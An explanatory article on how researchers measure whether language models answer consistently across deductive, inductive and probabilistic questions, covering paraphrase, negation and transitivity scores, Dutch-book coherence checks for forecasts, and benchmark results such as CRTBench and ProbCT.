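# Testing whether language models reason consistently across deductive and inductive tasks

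## What deduction, induction and consistency mean for a language model

Deductive reasoning draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are true. Inductive reasoning goes from particular cases to a general rule or to new cases, and its conclusion can be false even when every observation behind it is accurate. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text that looks like both kinds of reasoning, and researchers have built many tests of whether the models' answers are consistent, meaning that they fit together. False answers can be consistent with one another, and a single correct answer is not enough to show consistency. Studies also differ in what they measure as "consistency".

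### Deduction, induction and abduction

The standard example of deduction has the form "All As are Bs; this is an A; so this is a B." *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "All apples are red; this fruit is an apple; so this fruit is red." The first premise is false, since some apples are green, but the argument is still valid. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The textbook chapter *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* explains that "All humans are mortal, Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal" would still be valid if Socrates turned out to have been an alien, even though one premise would then be false. Testers rely on this to write premises that are about invented creatures, or plainly untrue, without changing the right answer about validity.

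For induction the usual example is swans. Someone who has seen only white ones concludes that all swans are white, and then visits Australia.

In a deductive inference the premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive one they only support it. Textbooks often add that deduction runs from the general to the particular and induction the other way, which is a useful rule of thumb but fails as a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Problem of Induction* gives a counterexample: New York and Delaware each lie east of the Mississippi, so any state that is either New York or Delaware lies east of the Mississippi. This inference is deductive, though it runs from particular premises to a general conclusion. Induction can also have a particular conclusion. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for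 comparing AI abilities with human ones, defines induction as drawing general conclusions but illustrates it with a prediction about a single event, tomorrow's sunrise. Shanahan (2022), in the encyclopedia article *Deductive and Inductive Arguments*, finds problems with each of a range of proposals for distinguishing the two kinds of argument, and considers asking only which standard to evaluate an argument by. Testers do something close to this when they decide in advance whether an answer must follow from the premises or only be well supported by them.

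Several studies also use the term abduction, which means inference to an explanation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship, but then someone sees them jogging together. You conclude that they have made up, because that would best explain the jogging.

Authors distinguish induction from abduction in different ways. Under the encyclopedia's definition, induction appeals only to observed frequencies, while abduction appeals to explanation, possibly with frequencies as well. Inferring from many grey elephants that all elephants are grey would then be abduction if the reason for the inference is that it best explains the observations. The philosopher Gilbert Harman instead treated induction as a special kind of abduction. Papers on language models also use the terms differently. *An Incomplete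 Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) reserves "induction" for going straight from examples to a new case, and uses "abduction" when the model first writes down a rule. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) treats writing down the rule as the central case of induction, and calls going straight to the next case analogy, which it classes as a special form of induction. The same experiment can therefore appear under either name, so comparing "inductive" scores across papers requires checking what the model had to produce rather than relying on the label.

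### What goes into the model and what comes out

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters), which developers train on enormous amounts of text until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. It produces an answer one piece at a time by repeating this prediction. At each step the network gives probabilities for the possible next pieces and the software picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Burnell and colleagues warn that these differences can be very large on complex tasks. To avoid this variation, people who test consistency usually set the software to always pick the most probable piece, where the model allows it. If the answers to two questions then conflict, the conflict has little to do with chance and more to do with the questions.

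The prompt is the text that the model receives. It contains the question, any instructions, and sometimes in-context examples, which are worked cases placed before the question. Liu, Neubig and Andreas use arithmetic to illustrate the difference between deductive and inductive tasks. In the deductive task, the prompt gives the rule y = 5x + 3, and the model has to apply it to the input −3. In the inductive task, the prompt leaves out the rule and lists pairs such as input 5 with output 28, and the model has to work out the output for −3 from those. The model's parameters do not change in either case, so what it learns from the examples lasts only while they remain in the prompt.

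Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each new piece of text depends on everything before it, so a model can write out a sub-result and then build on it, which it can't do if it answers at once. A user can request this text ("think step by step"), but many recent models produce it unprompted because their developers trained them to. Some of these models have a setting, often called reasoning effort, that controls how much of it they produce, and the effects of this setting are quite different from those of a request.

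### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency is agreement between answers that are related by logic, probability or a shared rule, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model answers that whales are fish, that all fish breathe through gills, and that whales breathe through gills. These answers are consistent, but the first and last are false. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the fabrications known as hallucinations, defines logical inconsistency as contradiction within a response, regardless of its factual accuracy. In its example, a response meant to describe Joe Biden's record in office credits him with a tariff policy during Trump's term. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) also treats self-consistency and agreement with reality as separate requirements. It offers methods for repairing self-consistency,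 but none that achieves both at once.

Conversely, a model can be nearly always right on a set of questions and still contradict itself when they are reworded. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reports an example. Its benchmark has 350 question families, each made of a base question and four rewordings whose correct answers follow from the answer to the base question. One family states that the ground is wet whenever it rains and that it is raining now. The base question asks whether the ground is wet, and one rewording asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, tested in April 2026 with its reasoning setting off, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. If rewording made no difference and errors fell at random,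 98.9% accuracy on each question would give all five correct answers in about 95% of families. In roughly 135 families, the model answered the base question correctly but got at least one rewording wrong. Accuracy on the base questions would not distinguish it from OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 98.6% on them but got all five versions right in 96.9% of the families.

(A family passes only if every answer is correct, so a model that was wrong five times in perfect agreement would fail it as well. The score is a blend of the two ideas.)

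Accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort to high, its family score rose from 60.3% to 85.4%, but its accuracy on the base questions fell from 98.9% to 96.0%. The larger GPT-5.4's family score stayed at 86.6%, while its accuracy on the base questions fell from 98.9% to 92.9%. Asking GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step, with the reasoning setting off, moved its family score to 61.7%, a change too small to distinguish from noise. More reasoning text therefore doesn't always improve consistency, and results from raising reasoning effort don't establish what step-by-step prompting will do, or the reverse.

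Averages can also hide contradictions because gains and losses cancel. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions and put them to 13 models. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5%, yet in the worst case 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5, now a historical model, had an accuracy of 52.3% with the original wordings and 52.7% when they took its most common result across the paraphrases, but the result changed for 16.5% of the questions. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are historical, but gains and losses can cancel with any model.

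People who rely on a model normally ask a question once, in their own words, and see one answer. They can't tell from a published accuracy figure whether a different phrasing would have produced the opposite answer. Gu and Chen single out legal reasoning and medical diagnosis, where a decision rests on many connected answers. If two of those answers contradict each other, the conclusion has no support even though one of them is right.

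### Four things "consistent" can mean

Suppose a shop refunds a purchase if the customer returns it within 30 days with a receipt. A model answering questions about this policy can be inconsistent in four ways.

A language model can give incompatible answers to equivalent questions. For example, it may say yes when asked whether a customer with a receipt gets a refund on day 20, but no when asked whether it is false that she gets no refund. Liu, Fu and colleagues are referring to such cases when they describe consistency as invariance to logically equivalent inputs. Test designers usually also negate the original question, which reverses the correct answer, so they check whether each answer is the one implied by the model's other answers.

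A language model can accept premises and reject what follows from them. For example, it may answer that every refund requires a receipt and that Ana has no receipt, but then answer that Ana can have a refund. The three questions are not rewordings of one another, and the contradiction appears only when the answers are compared. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats consistency in this way, as a set of logical constraints across many questions. One of the repairs it describes is BeliefBank, a 2021 system by Kassner and colleagues that stores a model's answers, uses a solver to flip those that clash badly with the rest, and feeds the revised set back as context for later questions. The constraints do not require the answers to be true. A model can stay consistent while rejecting a premise, but not while accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion.

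A model can also state one rule and answer according to another. For example, a model shown a list of past refund decisions might write that the shop gives refunds within 30 days of purchase, then predict a refund for a customer who came on day 40. This can happen whether the written rule is right or wrong. In the number tasks of Liu, Neubig and Andreas, whether GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the correct function had essentially no relation to whether it predicted the correct output from the examples.

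Finally, behaviour can depend on whether the prompt states the rule or shows it through examples. The model handles refunds correctly when given the policy but badly when given only past decisions. In the same 2024 study, GPT-4-turbo got about 30% of outputs right from five examples of a function and 96% when the prompt gave the function itself. It is debatable whether such a gap is an inconsistency, since the model has not contradicted anything and may simply have failed to find the rule. The term fits best when both prompts carry the same information, which requires examples that single out the intended rule. Five points are more than enough to identify a straight line, but only if the function is known to be linear.

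### Why induction needs its own standard

If two people disagree about whether a conclusion follows from the same premises, at least one of them has made a mistake. But they can disagree about which number comes next in 2, 4, 8 without either making a logical error, because more than one rule fits those numbers. One person might keep doubling and answer 16, while the other adds 2, then 4, then 6, and answers 14.

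Chen and colleagues count this openness among the main characteristics of induction. For the sequence −1, 1, −1, 1, they accept both (−1)ⁿ and cos(nπ), which also agree on every later term. A tester who compares predictions will therefore see no difference between the two formulas, but one who compares the written rule with an answer key may mark a correct rule wrong. Doubling and its rival, by contrast, differ at the fourth number, so the tester needs some reason beyond the examples to prefer one of them.

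Support in induction also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Relativism* points out that a large, unbiased poll supports a forecast better than a small, skewed one. An inductive argument's form does not determine its strength. "Every piece of copper so far has conducted electricity, so the next one will" is a good inference. "Everyone I have met today is under forty, so the next person will be" has the same form but is a poor inference. A deductive test can use nonsense words because only form matters, but an inductive test has to assume something about which patterns are reasonable to expect.

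A valid conclusion still follows whatever premises are added, but new information can undermine an inductive or abductive conclusion. If you learned that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money to sort out, you might sensibly stop believing that they are friends again. A model that revises its guess about a rule after seeing another example may therefore be reasoning well, but one that withdraws a valid conclusion because a sentence was added to the prompt has made an error. A test that counted every changed answer as an inconsistency would penalise both.

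Inductive reasoning still has to meet two requirements. First, a proposed rule has to reproduce the cases it came from. If the list [5, 9] turns into [9, 5], then "swap the first and last elements" is a possible rule, but "add one to the first element" is wrong because it gives [6, 9]. Second, once a model has settled on a rule, its later answers have to follow that rule until the model gives it up. The looser standard for induction doesn't apply to those answers, because applying a stated rule to a case is deduction.

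## How consistency is scored

Every consistency score measures how often two or more answers have the relation they should. For yes-or-no answers, that relation comes from logic; for probabilities, from probability theory; and for answers about a pattern, from the rule behind the pattern. Most of these scores can be calculated without knowing the right answers, which makes them easy to use. But a model with no knowledge can do well on some of them, so it helps to know which uninformative ways of answering score well on each one.

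### Paraphrase, negation and transitivity

Write a(q) for a model's answer to question q. If q′ is a paraphrase of q, the two answers should match.

paraphrase agreement = pairs with a(q) = a(q′) ÷ all pairs

Suppose a tester words a question five ways and the model answers yes four times and no once. The five answers make ten pairs, and six of them match, so pairwise agreement is 60%. The score would be zero if all five answers had to match, and 80% if it were the share of answers in the majority. Answers can also match by chance. A model that picks yes or no at random with equal probability agrees with itself half the time, and two independent yes-or-no answers that are each 80% likely to be right agree 68% of the time (64% both right, 4% both wrong).

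For a statement S and its denial, a model should accept exactly one.

negation consistency = pairs with exactly one of S and not-S accepted ÷ all pairs

A model fails the negation test if it accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", or if it rejects both. A model that accepts only "Paris is not in France" passes, because the test doesn't check whether answers are true. A model that says yes to everything has perfect paraphrase agreement but scores zero on negation, so a paraphrase score published alone is weak evidence of consistency.

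Transitivity ties three answers together. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites an older question-answering model called Macaw, which answered yes to "Is a sparrow a bird?" and "Does a bird have feet?" but no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" Only that combination, yes-yes-no, breaks the rule. The other seven of the eight possible combinations satisfy it, mostly because the model has rejected a premise and so owes nothing further. A coin-flipping model would therefore score 87.5%. It is stricter to count only the cases where the rule has some force:

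transitivity = triples with all three accepted ÷ triples with both premises accepted

The coin-flipper then falls to 50%, although the model that always says yes still gets full marks.

Transitivity also applies to preferences. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates it, because its preferences form a cycle. *Aligning with Logic* (2024) defines a score, s_tran(K), that measures how free of such cycles a model's preferences are across up to 1,000 sampled subsets of K items. The score tends to fall as K grows because larger subsets have more chances to contain a cycle, so models' scores are comparable only at the same K.

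### Whole families and whole rules

Family consistency, the headline score in Gu and Chen's benchmark, requires every version of a question to get the right answer.

family consistency = families with every version right ÷ all families

A family fails if its five answers are consistent but wrong, so the score mixes accuracy with consistency. A tester can separate the two by also reporting the share of families with consistent answers, right or wrong. Subtracting the score from that share gives the share of families that the model gets consistently wrong.

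A family score is hard to interpret without a baseline. GPT-5.4-mini answers 98.9% of base questions correctly. If it did equally well on the four rewordings and its errors were independent, it would answer all five questions correctly in 0.989⁵, or about 94.6%, of families. Its actual score is 60.3%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The way the errors were distributed cannot explain this gap, because five error rates of 1.1% would make at most 5.5% of families fail, even if no two errors fell in the same family. The rewordings must therefore have been harder than the base questions. For 39.7% of families to fail, the average error rate on the rewordings must have been at least 9.6%.

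A fairer baseline is the product of the model's actual accuracies on each version. Errors cluster in the same families if the observed score is higher than this product, and are spread across more families than chance would predict if it is lower. The score also depends on the number of versions in each family. A model with 95% accuracy per question and independent errors would score 77% with five versions and 60% with ten, so scores from benchmarks with different family sizes are not directly comparable.

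Tests of induction have a similar pair of scores. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, gave a model a few examples of a hidden rule and then several new inputs for the same rule. If a is the share of new inputs that the model gets right for one rule, then:

raw accuracy = average of a over all rules

task accuracy = rules with a = 1 ÷ all rules

If a model is tested on ten rules with five new inputs each and misses one input on every rule, its raw accuracy is 80% and its task accuracy is zero. If its ten misses all fall on two rules, both scores are 80%. In one of the datasets of Qiu and colleagues, GPT-4, an older model, had 61.7% raw accuracy and 0% task accuracy when it answered directly. They took such gaps as a sign that the model may have reached some correct answers without using the intended rule. That is plausible, but a model that applied the right rule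 carelessly would also show a gap. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each input right, its task accuracy with five inputs per rule would be about 33%.

### Why degrees of belief suit induction

Since the same cases can support different conclusions, a yes-or-no test of induction has little to check. A tester can still require that the strengths of a model's beliefs be consistent with each other under the rules of probability.

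P(A) + P(not A) = 1

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 40% chance breaks the rule for negation. People are also known to break the rule for conjunctions, for example by judging "rain and wind" more likely than "rain". The last formula is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E.

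The usual argument for these rules is that an agent who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent that assigns 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B when exactly one of them must happen. If the agent treats those probabilities as fair prices for bets that pay 1, it will buy both bets for 1.10, collect 1, and lose 0.10 whichever happens. Such a set of bets is called a "Dutch book", and one exists precisely when the stated probabilities break the axioms. A chatbot doesn't usually place bets, but a person who acted on both of its figures would be exposed to the same kind of loss.

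Bayes' theorem governs how beliefs should change with evidence, while the other two rules govern beliefs held at a single moment. Suppose someone gives even odds to "all swans are white" and "half of swans are white". A randomly met swan is twice as likely to be white if the first claim is true, so each white swan doubles the odds on that claim. After three white swans the odds are 8 to 1, or about 89%. One black swan would reduce the probability to zero. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against the first claim would reach only about 7% after three white swans, but both people would have updated correctly. Coherence in induction is like validity in deduction in that it depends on the steps of the reasoning, not on whether the starting points are right.

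Coherence is also separate from calibration, which is tested more often. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Those scores don't distinguish reliable answers from guesses. If its overall accuracy is 70%, the model could also incoherently give 70% to each of two mutually exclusive answers.

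### Checking forecasts before the outcome

Coherence tests are especially useful for forecasts because they can be applied before the outcomes are known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten relations into tests and ran them on models from that year. They also measured how strongly violations of each relation correlated with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The table also shows how a forecaster that always says 50% would do.

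| Check | Relation | Always-50% passes? | Correlation with Brier score (market questions / news questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | Yes | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence (A implies B) | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Yes | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A), P(B) | Yes | 0.68 / 0.54 |
| Or | the larger of P(A), P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) | Yes | 0.14 / −0.24 |
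| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No | 0.20 / 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 / 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No | 0.78 / 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 / −0.11 |

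The know-nothing forecaster, which gives every question the same answer, satisfies seven of the ten relations. On the news questions, the three it breaks are also the three that correlated most strongly with accuracy. The exact correlations deserve little weight, because the set of forecasters was small and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains some of the correlation. Still, satisfying a relation that a constant answer can also satisfy is weak evidence of a model's understanding.

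The size of a violation needs a scale too. A plain difference treats forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for A and not-A as no worse than forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, since each pair misses 1 by a tenth. Paleka and colleagues instead calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. With p for P(A) and q for P(not A), the profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

which is zero when p + q = 1. It comes to about 0.010 for 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. An event that a forecaster puts at 1% when its other answer implies 11% is a serious matter for an insurer, and the formula reflects that. With 0.01 as the threshold for failure, OpenAI's o1-mini, now a historical model, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions.

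Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair forecasts by adjusting them until they satisfied a given relation. This improved consistency on the relations they adjusted for, but did not reliably improve consistency on others or make the forecasts more accurate. Training a model towards a single consistency score could likewise raise that score without improving the model's accuracy or its consistency on other relations.

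### What recent models' probabilities look like

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that models often broke probability identities, with systematic errors like those people make. Recent models do much better on the simple rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that, in English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

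Models still differ on harder relations. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested the relation listed as expected evidence in the table above, using an unknown that the model had to infer from records. In one item, a newspaper and two other sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these quantities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one its other answers implied.

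The gap averaged 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For the main comparison, Potash used a log-odds scale, on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the range. On that scale, the gaps were 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.37 for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5. For every model, the probabilities of the possible states typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, so checking only those sums would not have revealed the differences.

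A gap can come from unstable answers or from conflicting beliefs. Potash separated the two by asking some items in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's gaps stayed away from zero under every wording, so asking again would not remove them.

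In each of the seven models, answers with large gaps were on average at least twice as far from the truth as those with small gaps, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. Large gaps can therefore flag likely errors without an answer key, but they don't show which answer to distrust. The figure computed from the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half the cases for each model.

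How a tester obtains the probabilities can affect the consistency score as much as which model produces them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far P(A) + P(not A) was from 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the deviation was 0.293 when the probabilities came from the model's first predicted word and 0.122 when the model wrote them as numbers. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities directly, the deviation was 0.064.

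Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on two-step questions, where anyone who gets the whole question right must also have the second step right. Confidence in the whole should therefore never exceed confidence in the second step. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. When they had the model rate its own answers, violations fell to 4.9%, but only because nearly all its ratings were close to 1, which left little room for one to exceed the other. The sampling measure also has a weakness, because it relies on the assumption that variation between samples reflects the model's uncertainty.

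Consistency scores also depend on whether the questions are asked in one chat or in separate ones. Filbry and colleagues asked about related future events in separate chats and could construct Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked for all the probabilities in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The models can evidently apply the rules when all the numbers are in the same chat. A test within one chat measures whether a model can make its answers fit together, while separate chats come closer to testing whether it already had a settled belief.

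### Measuring how beliefs change

Bayes' theorem gives a test of updating that needs no correct prior. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used it in the form of a ratio between two hypotheses, which removes P(E):

P(H₁ given E) ÷ P(H₂ given E) = (P(E given H₁) ÷ P(E given H₂)) × (P(H₁) ÷ P(H₂))

One test item asks whether a speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or Shakespeare, given that the speaker prefers "social observers". If the model's own probabilities make that remark four times as likely from an Austen reader as from a Shakespeare reader, the remark should raise its odds on Austen fourfold. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation, over thousands of such cases, between the logarithm of the factor by which the odds should change and the logarithm of the factor by which they do change.

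They applied it to models of up to about 15 billion parameters that had only been pretrained on text, and the largest in each family scored between 0.60 and 0.74. These models are now old, but the measure has a flaw that also applies to newer ones. A correlation ignores scale, so a model whose changes were always a third of the expected size would still score a perfect 1. The observed changes were typically between 30% and 48% of the expected ones. Reports of the correlation therefore also need to include the slope of observed against expected changes.

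*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to models playing games and finds that it declines as the interaction goes on. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) starts from a different requirement, the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. A reasoner who expects tomorrow's evidence to raise its confidence on average should therefore be more confident today.

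Models seem to be much more consistent when they produce reasoning text. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions about animals, and compared each model's final beliefs with the results of applying Bayes' theorem to the model's own judgments of the separate answers. The two diverged after a few questions when models didn't use reasoning, but Gemma-4-31B with reasoning switched on stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

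### ProbCT: logical relations between next-word probabilities

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbCT, a test suite that tests the probabilities a model gives for the next word against logical relations. It covers transitivity, implication, negation and two kinds of exclusivity (an animal can't be both a mammal and a reptile, and Paris can't be in both Germany and France). The calculation runs as follows for the pair "A computer is an airplane" and "A computer is not an airplane".

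A small model, SmolLM2-135M, gives "airplane" a tiny probability in both sentences, because many other words could also come next. Richardson and colleagues rescale each figure by the number of plausible alternatives, which yields 0.58 for the negative sentence and 0.001 for the positive one. Treating the two as independent, the probability that exactly one holds is 0.58 × 0.999 + 0.42 × 0.001, or about 0.58. A model with no information would get 0.5. The final score is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the model achieves:

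score = (s − s₀) ÷ (1 − s₀)

where s is the model's figure and s₀ is the chance level. Here that makes 0.16. The chance level is 0.5 for negation, 0.75 for implication and 0.875 for transitivity, so the correction deals with the inflated transitivity scores of a coin-flipper.

Richardson and colleagues tested 12 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, none trained to converse, and counted how often each beat chance. With two independent probabilities, a pair beats chance only when one is above 0.5 and the other below. On negation, the models managed this in only 15.9% to 23.1% of cases, less often than random guessing would. In roughly four cases out of five, adding the word "not" did not move the completion's probability across 0.5.

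On transitivity and implication, larger models often did worse. The smallest Gemma 3 model beat chance on 81.0% of transitivity items and the 12-billion-parameter one on 40.4%. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse, and the detailed results support this caution. The larger models gave less probability to broad completions ("A golden retriever is a mammal") relative to specific ones ("A golden retriever is a dog"). People who write about golden retrievers call them dogs more often than mammals, so a better predictor of text may look less consistent on this score. Some results also depend heavily on the rescaling. The larger Gemma model's score for places rose from about 20% to 44% or 59% under two other methods, though negation stayed poor under all of them. ProbCT is much more informative about what training on text alone produces than about the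 chatbots people use.

### Scores that join deduction and induction

Two further scores compare answers across the kinds of reasoning. For the first, a tester shows the model some examples and asks it for a rule h, in words or code, and for direct answers to new inputs. An interpreter, a program that applies rules exactly, then works out what h implies for each input x, which Qiu and colleagues write as I(h)(x).

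agreement with own rule = inputs where the direct answer equals I(h)(x) ÷ all inputs

In the refund example, a model that writes the 30-day rule and then predicts refunds on days 10, 20 and 40 agrees with its own rule on two of the three inputs. The rule h must be precise enough for a program to run, and if another model translates it into code, a translation error will look like an inconsistency. Models may also write different rules on different runs, so a careful tester repeats the request to see how much of the disagreement comes from this variation.

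The other score puts the same inputs to the model under the stated-rule condition and the examples-only condition.

agreement between conditions = inputs with the same answer in both ÷ all inputs

Papers often report only the accuracy in each condition, which doesn't show how many items the model got right in both. If a model gets 80 of 100 items right in each condition, it could have got anywhere from 60 to 80 right in both. These limits come from the "and" relation in the forecasting table, which gives a minimum of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and a maximum of 0.8.

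| Overlap | Right in both | Right only with the rule stated | Right only from examples | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Largest possible | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

With yes-or-no answers, agreement between the two conditions would be 60%, 68% and 100% in the three rows, even though accuracy is 80% in both conditions in every row. With open-ended answers, agreement in the bottom row could be as low as 80%, because the model could give different wrong answers to the same question.

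A high overlap in errors between the two conditions doesn't prove a shared ability, because some items are hard in any condition and tend to produce errors in both. A tester can allow for this by comparing items of similar difficulty, or by asking the same items twice under one condition to see how much overlap repetition alone produces.

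## Tests that reword one logical question

Gu and Chen's CRTBench tests deductive consistency with families of questions, each made by rewording one question several times. *InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, uses a similar design, with 1,200 seed problems in four equivalent forms each. CRTBench is smaller, but it records which logical operation each rewording applies, so it can show where a model goes wrong.

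### One family and its five questions

CRTBench has 50 question families in each of seven categories: propositional logic (if-then statements), syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers ("all" and "some"), multi-step inferences, nested negation, and conditional fallacies. The table shows every version in the rain family mentioned earlier, which belongs to propositional logic. Each version also tells the model that it is raining.

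| Version | Rule in the prompt | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | If it is raining, then the ground is wet. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Contrapositive | If the ground isn't wet, it isn't raining. | Is the ground wet? | Yes |
| Double negation | Same as base | Is it not the case that the ground is not wet? | Yes |
| Negation flip | Same as base | Is the ground not wet? | No |
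| Passive voice | Same as base | Is the ground made wet? | Yes |

All 350 families contain a double negation and a negation flip. The other two rewordings depend on the category. Families about De Morgan's laws use the equivalence between "not both A and B" and "either not A or not B", and quantifier families replace "all A are B" with sentences such as "no A fails to be B". The passive voice is a control because it changes the wording without adding a logical operator. A model that fails passive rewordings as often as contrapositive ones probably has trouble with unfamiliar wording in general.

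Gu and Chen tested five models in April 2026, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Newer models have since replaced all five. A model passes a rewording only if it also gets the base question right.

| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negation flip | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% | 94.6% | 98.7% |
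| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

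GPT-5.4-mini's low family score comes largely from the contrapositive. Of the 139 families it failed, it failed the contrapositive version in 80. In the rain example, the base question only requires applying the rule forwards. The contrapositive version gives the rule as "if the ground is dry, it is not raining", and the model has to reason backwards from the rain to conclude that the ground is wet. The two rules are equivalent, but the second question takes more work, so the family score partly measures whether a model can do the extra reasoning. High reasoning effort raised the contrapositive result by 22 points, which explains much of the rise in the family score.

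Gu and Chen conclude that logical operations cause the inconsistency and that models handle surface rewording easily. That fits GPT-5.4-mini, which passed 98.7% of the passive versions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse on the passive than on the contrapositive or double negation, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally badly on all three. The passive control is also imperfect, because "Is the ground made wet?" is about a process, and a careful reader might hesitate over it.

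### What higher reasoning effort changed

GPT-5.4 passed 303 of the 350 families both with reasoning off and with high effort, but not the same 303. High effort raised its family consistency from 50% to 94% on nested negation, from 84% to 98% on conditional fallacies, and from 86% to 100% on propositional logic. Its consistency on quantifiers fell from 92% to 20%, which cancelled those gains.

Unlike the rest, the nested-negation questions supply no premises. One family asks whether cats are mammals and nests that claim inside one or more denials, so the right answer depends on a known fact as well as on the number of denials. A model that ignored every "not" and answered yes from memory would get four of that family's five questions right, missing only the one with three denials. The jump from 50% to 94% may therefore reflect better handling of a single hard question per family. A cleaner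 test would state a premise about invented things and ask about that.

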